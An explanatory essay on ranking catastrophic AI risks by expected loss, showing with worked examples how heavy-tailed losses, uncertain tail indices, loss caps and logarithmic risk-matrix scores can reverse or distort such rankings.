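# Ranking Catastrophic AI Risks by Expected Loss When Losses Are Heavy-Tailed

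## Expected loss, heavy tails and risks without a record

Risk ranking puts possible harms in order so that a government, company or insurer with a limited budget can decide which to deal with first. The usual method multiplies how often a harm occurs by how much damage it does each time. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence contributes to harm on the scale of mass deaths or the failure of a country's infrastructure. It is now ranked against harms that occur every day, but the usual method suits it poorly because the worst outcomes may account for most of the total damage and none of them has happened yet.

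### From risk to expected loss

Official standards define "risk" in different ways. ISO 31000, a general guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (ISO, 2018), which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Safety engineers use a narrower definition. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm to people with its severity, because they consider protecting human life the main concern with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

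Expected loss is the average of the possible losses in a period, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a company thinks its customer-service chatbot has a 90% chance of causing no loss next year, a 9% chance of causing a loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of causing a loss of $50 million. The expected loss is $90,000 plus $500,000, or $590,000. No year will cost that amount, and about 85% of it comes from an outcome that the company will probably never see. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, warns that an expected loss can be small while a severe outcome remains possible.

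Expected loss also depends on which losses are counted. *R-BED* distinguishes a business's total exposure from the incremental loss, which is the loss with the AI system minus the loss that would have occurred without it. The incremental loss can be negative. For example, a diagnostic system that misses some tumours may still miss fewer than the doctors it replaces.

### The frequency-times-severity rule

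Actuaries seldom write down a probability for every possible yearly total. They model the number of events and the size of each event separately, an approach that *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, presents as the collective risk model. Call the number of events in a year N and the losses from the individual events Z₁, Z₂ and so on. The year's total loss is

S = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

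Now hold the count at some value n. Averages add, so the expected total for a year with n events is n × E[Z], where E[Z] is the average loss per event. The count itself varies from year to year, and weighting each value of n by its probability gives

E[S] = Σ P(N = n) × n × E[Z] = E[N] × E[Z]

Under the frequency-times-severity rule, expected annual loss is the number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. A harm that occurs 200 times a year and costs $5,000 each time has an expected loss of $1 million a year, and so does a harm that occurs once every fifty years and costs $50 million.

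Separating the two factors is useful because they change for different reasons. In the textbook's examples, an insurer that relaxes its standards to win customers may get more claims but not larger ones, while inflation raises the cost of each claim without changing the number of claims.

The derivation assumes that E[Z] is finite, which is a less safe assumption than it sounds. It also assumes that the number of events is independent of their sizes, since otherwise the average loss per event in a year with n events could depend on n. *GEMAct* (2023), a software package for insurance modelling, further assumes that losses are independent of one another, but calculating the average does not require this. As *R-BED* sets out, expected losses add up even when the losses depend on one another, provided that they are finite and no loss is counted twice. Dependence does affect other quantities,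 including the chance that many losses occur together.

The condition on count and size fails in ordinary data. *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) reports a significant negative association between how often policyholders claim and how much they claim, and shows that ignoring it can bias an insurer's decisions. In a hypothetical example, one year brings a single loss of $10 million and the next brings three losses of $2 million each, so the true average is $8 million a year. An analyst who averages the typical loss in each year ($10 million and $2 million) gets $6 million, and multiplying that by the average of two events a year gives $12 million. Averaging over all four events instead gives $4 million per event and the right total for those two years, but that figure will mislead if the number of events changes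 and their sizes change with it.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply this model to catastrophic AI risk in *Dark Speculation*. In their version, catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each causes a loss with mean ξ, so the expected loss from catastrophes is λ × ξ per year. They assume that ξ is finite. They also note that someone must be able to specify how large the losses would be if an event occurred, which requires some idea of what the event is. A motor insurer rarely has to think about this precondition.

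### Why organisations rank this way

The rule is appealing because it puts different kinds of harm on one scale. A manager has no natural way to compare a weekly privacy complaint with a fire in a data centre, but can compare their expected losses in dollars per year. Safeguards can be valued on the same scale, so a measure that halves the frequency of a harm with an expected loss of $1 million a year is worth up to $500,000 a year.

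In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) attribute the rule to ISO 31000. They say the standard advises organisations to prioritise risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm. Citing the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, they add that organisations have to triage because resources are finite and risks differ in severity.

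The standard itself is looser, and multiply-and-rank is an interpretation of it. In the clause on risk analysis, ISO 31000 lists the likelihood of events and the magnitude of their consequences as factors to consider, alongside complexity, volatility, the effectiveness of existing controls and the analyst's level of confidence. In the clause on risk evaluation, ISO then asks organisations to compare the results with criteria they have set themselves. Neither clause includes multiplying likelihood by consequence. ISO also cautions that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and that combining techniques generally gives more insight in such cases. The wording of the standard may also change. ISS's *ISO/CD 31000*, a project entry on the site of Serbia's standards institute, gives 7 January 2026 as the start of the ballot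 on a revised draft.

Even where the numbers are good, spending in proportion to expected loss does not follow from the rule. A large risk that no available measure would reduce is a poor place for money, and a modest one with a cheap remedy is a good place. Ziosi and colleagues raise a different worry, which is that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare risks across domains or to allocate resources. Those are exactly the jobs for which organisations want the rule. (Many of them apply it in a rougher form, through a risk matrix that replaces the numbers with categories such as "unlikely" and "major".)

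### Thin tails and heavy tails

How reliable an average is depends on the shape of the underlying distribution. Among a thousand adults, the tallest accounts for barely more than a thousandth of the combined height, and adding another person hardly changes the average. Disaster losses are different because one earthquake or pandemic can cause greater losses than decades of smaller events combined. An average calculated the year before such an event may be nothing like one calculated the year after.

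The tail of a loss distribution is the part that covers the large losses. In an exponential distribution, every further step of a fixed size cuts the chance of a larger loss by the same factor, so very large losses soon become impossible for practical purposes. Human heights thin out faster still. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of larger losses falls more slowly than exponentially. (Writers on AI also use "fat-tailed" and "long-tailed", often for the same thing, though some statisticians reserve these words for narrower classes.)

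The standard example is the power law. If X is the loss from an event and θ is the smallest loss to which the law applies, then for any x of at least θ

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling the loss multiplies the chance of exceeding it by 2^−α, whatever the starting loss. An event is a quarter as likely to exceed $2 billion as to exceed $1 billion when α is 2, and half as likely when α is 1. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the rule has no finite E[Z] to use. Some heavy-tailed distributions always have a finite mean, including the log-normal, a common choice for insurance claims.

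The table compares three invented distributions of the loss from a single event. In both power laws θ is $1 million.

| Chance that one event costs more than | Exponential, mean $2 million | Power law, α = 2, mean $2 million | Power law, α = 1, infinite mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 148 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| $100 million | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10²¹⁷ | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |

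The exponential distribution and the power law with α at 2 have the same mean, so the rule ranks them equally when the number of events a year is the same. They also give nearly the same probability of a loss above $10 million, but very different probabilities of a loss above $100 million. Unless an analyst already knows which curve applies, they can therefore infer very little about how often losses will exceed $100 million from how often they exceed $10 million.

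Measurements have not yet settled whether losses from AI are heavy-tailed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), draws on incident databases, litigation and usage figures. Incidents per unit of use appear to be falling, while the upper bound on the loss from one incident appears to be rising. The study concludes that if little is done about the extremes, losses from agents could become heavy-tailed, with rare, severe events dominating the expected loss. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) instead assumes heavy tails, and argues that the mean then no longer summarizes what matters. That assumption is plausible for catastrophic harm, but it does not provide an estimate of α.

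### Harms with a record and harms without one

The argument so far has assumed that someone can count the events. Carpenter and colleagues trace the difficulty of working without a count to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty and keep "risk", in the narrow sense, for cases where the probabilities are known. In 2020, John Kay and Mervyn King added a harder case, radical uncertainty, in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. "Deep uncertainty" is the broader term for both cases, where analysts cannot agree on the probabilities or cannot complete the list. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a technical workshop, describes catastrophic AI risk in these terms, with experts disputing both the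 structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters. As a result, existing analyses are difficult to use for deciding which mitigations should come first.

Carpenter and colleagues sort events by whether anyone has observed them, has only imagined them, or has done neither. Liver damage from a new drug is a harm with a record. Doctors know what it looks like and what it costs, but not how often this drug at this dose will cause it. Some AI harms now have a record too. Saeri and colleagues say that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already hurt people daily, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds lawsuits over wrongful deaths and over AI systems that practise law without a licence. An analyst can count these harms and estimate their cost, though any errors in the reporting will carry over into the estimate.

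Some harms can be described in detail although no case exists. Carpenter and colleagues list the autonomous design of a new pathogen, a coordinated failure of power grids and unauthorised control of a nuclear arsenal. Ziosi and colleagues include loss of control over AI systems among the risks that are hard to measure because relevant historical data is lacking. A description can be enough to estimate severity. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, an attack that has never happened in any city. But the insurers had to report only losses, so the exercise gives no estimate of how often such an attack would occur.

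A single type of harm can belong to both groups, depending on its size. Ordinary cyberattacks have a long record, but there is none for cyberattacks on the scale of a civilisational disaster. To estimate the largest losses, an analyst therefore has to extend the curve past the data, and the table above shows how much the estimate then depends on the choice of curve. Carpenter and colleagues warn here of what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of treating the worst event in memory as the worst that can happen.

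Carpenter and colleagues think it impossible to anticipate every pathway by which a highly capable model might cause extreme damage, and they hold that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can specify the set of outcomes. The second claim may be slightly too strong. They concede that not all probability theorists accept the formulation they rely on, and a forecaster can always add a line for "anything else" and give it a probability. But the forecaster cannot say how large the loss on that line would be, or which safeguard would reduce it. The list of unknown harms does get shorter over time, as people describe harms that nobody had thought of before.

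If an organisation applies the rule mechanically, a harm with no recorded events gets a frequency of zero and therefore an expected loss of zero, so it ranks below a trivial complaint that a help desk receives every week. ISO's definition of likelihood allows for subjective judgement as well as measured frequency, so the organisation may use an expert's opinion or a model's output instead, but the ranking is then only as reliable as that estimate. This leaves two questions for anyone who wants to rank AI risks by expected loss. The first is whether frequency times average severity correctly ranks a harm that has a record and heavy-tailed losses. The second is whether the rule can rank a harm at all when there is no frequency to multiply.

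## What heavy tails do to an average loss

When there is a record of past harms, an analyst can estimate the expected loss by multiplying the frequency of events by their average loss. If losses follow a power law, the frequency is still fairly easy to estimate, but the average is harder because much of it can come from events too rare to appear in the record. The share that comes from such events depends on the tail index α.

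### The mean of a power law

The average of any loss that cannot be negative equals the area under its exceedance curve, which plots P(X > x) against x. For a power law with smallest loss θ, every loss exceeds every x below θ, so the curve stays at 1 up to that point and the area there is θ. Beyond θ the curve follows (θ/x)^α, and the area under it is θ/(α − 1) as long as α is greater than 1. Adding the two areas gives the mean:

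E[X] = θ + θ/(α − 1) = αθ/(α − 1)

This is called the Pareto distribution. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives the same formula for the mean when α is above 1, and an infinite mean when α is 1 or less.

Dividing the area beyond θ into bands, from θ to 2θ, 2θ to 4θ, 4θ to 8θ and so on, shows where the infinity comes from. Each band is twice as wide as the one before it, but the curve is lower by a factor of 2^α, so the area changes by a factor of 2^(1−α). When α is 1.5, each band has 71% of the area of the previous one, and the total soon approaches its limit. When α is 1.1, the figure is 93%, and bands very far out still add noticeably to the total. When α is 1, all the bands have the same area, and since there is no last band, the total grows without limit.

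| α | Mean loss per event | Share of the mean that comes from losses above 1,000θ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2θ | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3θ | 3% |
| 1.1 | 11θ | 50% |
| 1.03 | 34θ | 81% |
| 1.01 | 101θ | 93% |
| 1 or less | infinite | not defined |

A small error in α changes the mean much more near the bottom of this table than at the top. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.4 raises the mean from 3θ to 3.5θ. Lowering it from 1.1 to 1.01, a slightly smaller step, multiplies the mean by about nine.

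### A ranking that turns on the second decimal place

Suppose an organisation has to rank two risks. Risk A causes one event a year on average, with θ at $10 million and α at 1.5. Its mean loss is $30 million per event, so its expected loss is $30 million a year. Risk B causes one event every ten years on average, with the same θ but an α of 1.1. Its mean loss is $110 million per event, so its expected loss is $11 million a year. The frequency-times-severity rule ranks A well above B.

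Now suppose B's α is really 1.03. The mean loss per event rises to $343 million and the expected loss to $34 million a year, which moves B into first place. The order changes when α falls below about 1.034.

It would be very hard to tell whether α is 1.1 or 1.03 by watching events. About 6 in every 1,000 B events cost more than $1 billion if α is 1.1, compared with about 9 if α is 1.03, and B takes 10,000 years to produce 1,000 events.

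The two risks also differ in where their expected loss comes from. Half of A's comes from events above $40 million, which make up one event in eight, so a few decades of records will contain several of them. Half of B's, even at an α of 1.1, comes from events above about $10 billion, which make up roughly one event in 2,000 and occur about once every 20,000 years. An analyst who reports B's expected loss as $11 million a year is therefore making a claim about events that nobody is likely to have seen, even though B is supposed to be a harm with a record.

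### Estimating the tail index

Analysts usually estimate α with the Hill estimator, which relies on a convenient property of the power law. If X follows one, then ln(X/θ) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out. Averaging the logarithms therefore gives an estimate of 1/α, and logarithms are much better behaved than the losses themselves. In practice the analyst takes the k largest losses, X₁ down to X_k, and calculates

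α̂ = 1 / [(1/k) × Σ (ln X_j − ln X_k)]

*On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) reports that the estimate of 1/α is approximately normal in large samples, with a standard error of 1/(α√k). The standard error of the estimate of α is therefore about α/√k.

For a true α of 1.1, B's estimate has a standard error of 0.11 with 100 large losses and 0.22 with 25. With 100 losses, a 95% interval around 1.1 runs from about 0.88 to 1.32. The rule gives an infinite expected loss at the lower end and $4 million a year at the upper end. With 25 losses, the interval runs from about 0.67 to 1.53, which also includes A's α. Even with 100 losses, roughly one sample in four would give an α̂ below 1.034 and so wrongly rank B above A.

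These samples are larger than an analyst is likely to have. B would take 1,000 years to produce 100 losses, and the analyst would need about 1,100 losses to separate 1.1 from 1.034 by two standard errors. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* notes that real estimates sometimes use far fewer than a hundred observations.

The formula α/√k also assumes that the k largest losses follow a power law exactly, but most real losses do so only in the tail, if at all, so the analyst has to decide where the tail begins. A large k brings in ordinary losses that follow some other curve and bias the estimate, while a small k leaves too few losses to average. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to plot α̂ against k and look for a stretch where α̂ holds steady. Some data sets have no such stretch. As a rough guide, the paper suggests setting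 k at 1% to 5% of the sample, so 100 large losses would require a record of 2,000 to 10,000 events. The k that minimises the error also differs from one estimator to another, according to the review of earlier work in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026), so an analyst can't simply reuse a k that worked for another method.

The choice can determine whether the estimated mean is finite. In *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) reproduce such a plot for large marine liability claims. The estimates correspond to α values from about 0.9 to 1.25, and Albrecher and Beirlant conclude that a finite mean is questionable for these claims.

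To average over the uncertainty about α, an analyst could give each plausible value a probability, work out the expected loss for each and take the weighted average. That average is infinite if values at or below 1 get any probability, however small.

### Why averages of past losses run low

Averaging the recorded losses without using α works well for a thin-tailed harm. For B, it usually gives too low an answer because most records do not contain the events that account for most of the mean.

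When α is 1.1, half of all records of 100 B events have a largest loss below about $920 million, yet 64% of B's expected loss comes from events larger than that. The average loss in a typical record is about $50 million per event, while the true mean is $110 million, so the organisation would estimate B's expected loss at $5 million a year instead of $11 million. About nine records in ten have an average below the true mean. The rest contain a giant loss that pushes their average above it, sometimes far above. The average over all possible records therefore equals the true mean, but this helps little when an organisation has only one record.

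More data helps, but very slowly. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) reports simulations of a related quantity, the share of the total that comes from the largest 1% of losses. In a power law with B's α of 1.1, the true share is about 66%, and estimates of it remained severely biased even with samples of 100 million observations.

An analyst can't rely on the usual margin of error to reveal the problem either. It depends on the variance, which is infinite for any power law with α of 2 or less, including A and B. The analyst can still calculate a standard error from the recorded losses, but it will be misleadingly small when the record has missed the large events.

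Chen and Wang point out that when α is 1 or less, the sample average grows without limit as observations accumulate. If α is 0.8, for example, a record ten times as long has a typical average about 1.8 times as high, and the next tenfold extension raises it by the same factor again. Computer simulations have the same problem because they usually estimate a mean by averaging many simulated losses. Running a simulation for longer raises the estimate without making it more accurate.

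*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) therefore recommends estimating α first and calculating the mean from it, because estimates of α vary in a regular way, unlike averages of heavy-tailed losses. This improves the estimate for A but replaces one problem with another for B. About one in six 100-event records would give an α̂ of 1 or less, and the calculated mean would then be infinite, although B's true mean is $110 million.

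### The objection that real losses are bounded

Real losses cannot be infinite, because there is only so much property to destroy, and a war or a pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive. The mean of any real loss must therefore be finite, and an infinite mean looks like a flaw in the model.

The natural remedy is to cap the distribution at some largest possible loss H. If the model discards losses above H and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, the mean becomes

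E[X | X ≤ H] = αθ/(α − 1) × [1 − (θ/H)^(α−1)] / [1 − (θ/H)^α]

The mean of a truncated Pareto distribution is finite for every positive α. *On the Truncated Pareto Distribution with applications* (2008) notes that the general formula for the mean gives zero divided by zero at α = 1, where a separate expression with a logarithm replaces it.

If no single event can cost more than $10 trillion, A ranks first again. A's expected loss hardly changes, but B's, at an α of 1.03, drops from $34 million a year to about $12 million. About two-thirds of B's uncapped expected loss came from events above $10 trillion, which B would produce about once in 15 million years. With the cap, B overtakes A only if B's α is about 0.885 or lower.

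The objection is a good one, and for this pair of risks it removes the reversal described above. But the ranking now depends on the cap. The table gives expected losses in millions of dollars a year for several caps.

| Risk and α | Cap $100 billion | Cap $1 trillion | Cap $10 trillion | Cap $100 trillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1.5 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30 |
| B, 1.1 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 11 |
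| B, 1.03 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 34 |
| B, 0.9 | 13.6 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 36.1 | infinite |
| B, 0.8 | 21.3 | 36.0 | 59.4 | 96.5 | infinite |

With α at 0.9, B ranks below A under a $10 trillion cap and above it under a $100 trillion cap. With α at 0.8, the order changes at a cap somewhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Organisations assessing AI risks have good reasons to use different caps. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, while a regulator who counts harm to everyone has to allow for much larger losses. The two could rank A and B in opposite orders even if they agreed on every fact about them.

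The actuarial paper *A Note on the Upper-Truncated Pareto Distribution* (Clark, 2013) shows this sensitivity by tabulating the mean of a capped power law whose smallest loss is $1 million. When α is 1.95, raising the cap from $10 million to $1 billion raises the mean only from $1.84 million to $2.05 million. When α is 0.75, the same change raises it from $2.8 million to $13.9 million. Clark also remarks that the maximum possible loss may be hard to determine and that analysts may disagree about what is possible.

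#### Whether the data can reveal the cap

Loss data can sometimes reveal an upper limit on losses. In German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, Albrecher and Beirlant show that the largest annual totals are lower than predicted by the power law that fits the smaller ones. They use this deviation to estimate a maximum annual loss of 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings.

If the cap lies far beyond the recorded losses, the data show no bend. *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (2015) calls this light truncation and treats ordinary, uncapped methods as appropriate for it. B is an example, with α at 1.03 and a cap of $10 trillion. Fewer than one in 1,000 records of 100 events each would contain a loss above $1 trillion. The record would look the same with a cap of $10 trillion, a cap of $100 trillion or no cap, but the expected loss would differ.

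Fitting a cap changes the estimate of α. Clark fits a curve to the 21 earthquakes between 1900 and 2011 that killed at least 20,000 people. Without a cap, α is 0.90, so the mean is infinite. He then sets the cap at about 437,000 deaths by matching the average and the largest death toll in the sample, which lowers α to 0.57. The curve can fall less steeply because the cap already excludes earthquakes with millions of deaths. His statistical test cannot rule out the uncapped version, because without a cap a sample of 21 would still have a 17% chance of a largest toll as low as the one observed.

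The fitted maximum is only 38% above the worst earthquake in the sample, roughly as expected, since the method relies on the worst event to set the limit. The method is reasonable for an insurer that needs a stable model, but applying it to a harm whose worst cases have not happened yet comes close to assuming that they will be only modestly worse than what has already been seen.

#### Chen and Wang's reply

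Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models, although they accept that financial losses are finite, mainly because these models fit the data better in many relevant situations. They also warn against taking comfort from a finite sample average, since even data drawn from a distribution with an infinite mean has one. Modelers can cap the model or give it a lighter tail, but Chen and Wang say the results may then vary or even be misleading.

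In the example, the result also varies with how the model treats losses above H. Instead of discarding them, it can count each as a loss of exactly H, as an insurance policy with a limit would. For B at an α of 1.03 and a $10 trillion cap, this raises the expected loss only slightly, from $11.6 million to $12.3 million a year. At an α of 0.8, it raises it from $59 million to $75 million. Albrecher and Beirlant describe another option, tempering, in which the tail follows a power law up to a point and then declines faster without ever reaching zero. They suggest that this can happen with insurance claims because insurers inspect the largest ones more closely. Tempering is often more realistic than a sudden cut-off, but someone still has to decide where the faster decline begins.

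The reply is stronger as a warning about calculation than as a defence of an infinite expected loss. The objectors are right that B's expected loss is finite, but they cannot calculate it without knowing the cap, and for losses of this kind the cap is not in the record. An infinite mean in a fitted model is best read as a sign that the expected loss depends mainly on events larger than any in the data.

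#### The shadow mean

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to use both the record and the cap. They consider a loss Y between a lower limit L and a very high upper limit H. Nearly all observations fall far below H, so the data look as if they came from a power law with no upper limit, and the estimated α may be below 1. The true mean is finite but cannot be seen in the data, so they call it the shadow mean.

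Their method first stretches the data so that the upper limit disappears:

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

When Y is small compared with H, Z is almost equal to Y, so the recorded losses barely change. As Y approaches H, Z goes to infinity. The analyst can now fit an unbounded heavy-tailed distribution to Z by standard methods, obtaining α and a scale parameter σ, and then reverse the transformation to get the mean of Y. If the fit holds from L upwards, the result is

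E[Y] = L + (H − L) × e^(ασ/H) × (ασ/H)^α × Γ(1 − α, ασ/H)

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard software can evaluate. For B at an α of 1.03 with a $10 trillion limit, it gives $11.9 million a year, between the results of the two simpler caps. At an α of 0.8 it gives $69 million, again between them. Taleb and Cirillo prefer it to a hard cap because the transformation between Y and Z is smooth, which lets the analyst study the tail of Z with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations.

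*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* applies the shadow mean to war deaths, using an α of about 0.53. The estimated mean is three to four times the observed average, and 96% of the conflicts with more than 10,000 victims fall below it. The book presents the ratio as a general guideline rather than a precise finding, which seems right. The shadow mean corrects for the tendency of sample averages to run low, so it is clearly better than using the average of past wars directly. However, the analyst has to choose H. The world's population is a natural limit for war deaths, but there is no equally obvious limit for money losses from AI, and the table above shows how much the choice can matter.

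### Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall

Banks and insurers often describe the tail with two other numbers. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss exceeded with only a stated small probability, so a 99% VaR is the loss that one outcome in a hundred exceeds. Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss within the worst stated fraction of outcomes, here the worst 1%. For a power law and a confidence level p, Norton and colleagues give

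VaR = θ / (1 − p)^(1/α)

ES = α/(α − 1) × VaR, if α is greater than 1

VaR is finite for every α because it depends on a single point of the exceedance curve. For one B event, the 99% VaR rises smoothly as α falls past 1, from $658 million when α is 1.1 to $1 billion when α is 1 and $1.67 billion when α is 0.9.

ES is an average, so a heavy tail affects it as it affects the ordinary mean. If X follows a power law, the losses above any threshold do too, with the same α and with the threshold as their smallest loss. Their average is therefore α/(α − 1) times the threshold when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less, whether the threshold marks off the worst 1% of losses or the worst 0.001%. For one B event, the 99% ES is $7.2 billion when α is 1.1 and $30 billion when α is 1.03.

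VaR does not solve the problem, because it stays finite by leaving out how large the losses beyond the chosen point are. B has practically the same 99% VaR with a $10 trillion cap as with no cap at all. VaR can always rank risks, but the ranking depends on the probability chosen. Once in 100 years on average, an A event costs more than $215 million and a B event costs more than $81 million, so A looks worse. The once-in-10,000-years figures are $4.6 billion for A and $5.3 billion for B, which reverses the ranking.

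If two harms both have infinite mean severity, the frequency-times-severity rule ranks them equally, even if one occurs every year and the other every thousand years, because both have an infinite expected loss. The rule also assigns no value to a safeguard that halves a harm's frequency, since half of infinity is still infinity.

### Why pooling can make matters worse

Organisations normally share large, uncertain losses. If two companies face independent losses and each agrees to pay half of both, each company's expected loss stays the same, but each is less likely to face ruin. Insurance depends on this. When losses have an infinite mean, sharing them makes each company more likely to face ruin.

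Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that a weighted average of independent, identically distributed power-law losses with α of 1 or less is more likely to exceed every level above the minimum than a single such loss. They call this a diversification penalty. For two losses with α at exactly 1, the probability has a simple form:

P((X₁ + X₂)/2 > x) = θ/x + θ²/(2x²) × ln(2x/θ − 1)

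A company that keeps its own loss has a probability θ/x of losing more than x. Pooling raises that probability for every x above θ. With θ at $10 million, it raises a company's chance of losing more than $100 million from 10% to 11.5%. If α were 2 instead of 1, pooling would cut that chance from 1% to about 0.6%.

A company in the pool pays only half of any loss, but it now pays when either loss is large. When the tail is thin enough, halving brings most large losses below the level that would ruin the company. When α is 1 or less, many large losses are so far above that level that half of one would still ruin the company, and pooling has doubled its exposure to them.

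If the mean loss is finite, pooling cannot make the loss more likely to exceed every level, because that would raise the mean, and pooling does not change the mean. Pooling must therefore reduce the chance of exceeding at least some levels. This argument does not apply when the mean is infinite.

The theorem also covers losses that occur only if some unlikely event triggers them, which match severe AI harm more closely than losses that arrive every year. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that spreading exposure more evenly over such losses makes the total larger still, and *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes extensions to losses that do not all have the same distribution. It is less clear whether the result holds when losses tend to occur together, as they might well do if AI systems are built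 on the same model. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) extends it only to particular forms of positive dependence.

The bounded-loss objection is again only partly right. A capped loss has a finite mean, so pooling cannot be worse at every level of loss. But Chen and colleagues prove in the same paper that pooling is still worse at levels below a limit set by the caps and the shares. If two companies split their losses equally and each loss is capped at $10 trillion, pooling raises the chance of exceeding any level from the minimum up to $5 trillion. No company could survive a loss near the top of that range, so the cap makes no practical difference to the companies.

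The measures disagree once losses are capped. Chen and Wang report that organisations that judge capped losses by ES prefer to pool them, whereas one that uses VaR at a level below the limit prefers not to. Pooling doesn't change expected loss, so the frequency-times-severity rule cannot help them decide whether to pool.

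## Risk matrices and category scores

The frequency-times-severity rule requires a number for each factor, and many organisations have neither. They often use a risk matrix instead, which places each risk in a likelihood category and a severity category. Work on AI uses such categories too. A 2026 Delphi study, in which experts answered the same questions over several rounds, used a five-level severity scale, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers report risks in a matrix.

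### How a matrix produces a rating

An analyst chooses a band on each axis and reads the rating from the cell where the two meet. The bands can be words, such as "remote" and "catastrophic", or ranges of numbers. Under the British Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety Risk Matrices*, the cell can hold a description, a score or a priority category.

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified government assessment of emergencies such as floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts. It plots each one on a five-by-five grid. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands, with deaths and cost as two examples of how it measures impact:

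| Score | Chance of happening | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Both scales are logarithmic, with each step up multiplying the likelihood or the number of deaths by about five. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a county version with the same likelihood bands, labels the cells low, moderate, severe or critical.

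The national register plots the two scores without multiplying them, but some other organisations do multiply them. The product isn't an expected loss, because the scores only give an order. On the register's scale, a risk with a likelihood score of 4 is about 25 times as likely as one with a score of 2, not twice as likely. The table shows five invented risks scored on these bands.

| Chance | Deaths | Chance × deaths | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product of scores |
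|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 25 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2% | 125 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.4% | 625 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.08% | 3,125 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

All five have the same expected number of deaths, but multiplying the scores ranks the middle one first and the rarest one joint last. Adding the scores would give 6 every time, because scores on a logarithmic scale behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

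Wolters Kluwer, which publishes on risk management, finds the same mistake in an example matrix from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. The matrix's scores imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one, but the labels only give an order, so a ratio between their scores is meaningless.

### Cox's results

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

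A two-by-two matrix shows why the fraction is so small. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A risk is rated "high" if it is above 0.5 on both scales, "medium" if it is above on only one, and "low" otherwise. Every high-rated risk then has a larger expected loss than every low-rated risk. But a medium-rated risk can have an expected loss anywhere from almost 0 to 0.5, which overlaps with both of the other ratings. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, only one pair in eight consists of a high-rated risk and a low-rated one.

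Cox also describes range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner, gives an example with five hypothetical risks that all count as "medium", although their expected losses run from $9,000 to $10 million. Another risk on the same matrix counts as "high", although its expected loss of $90,000 is lower than that of three of the five medium risks.

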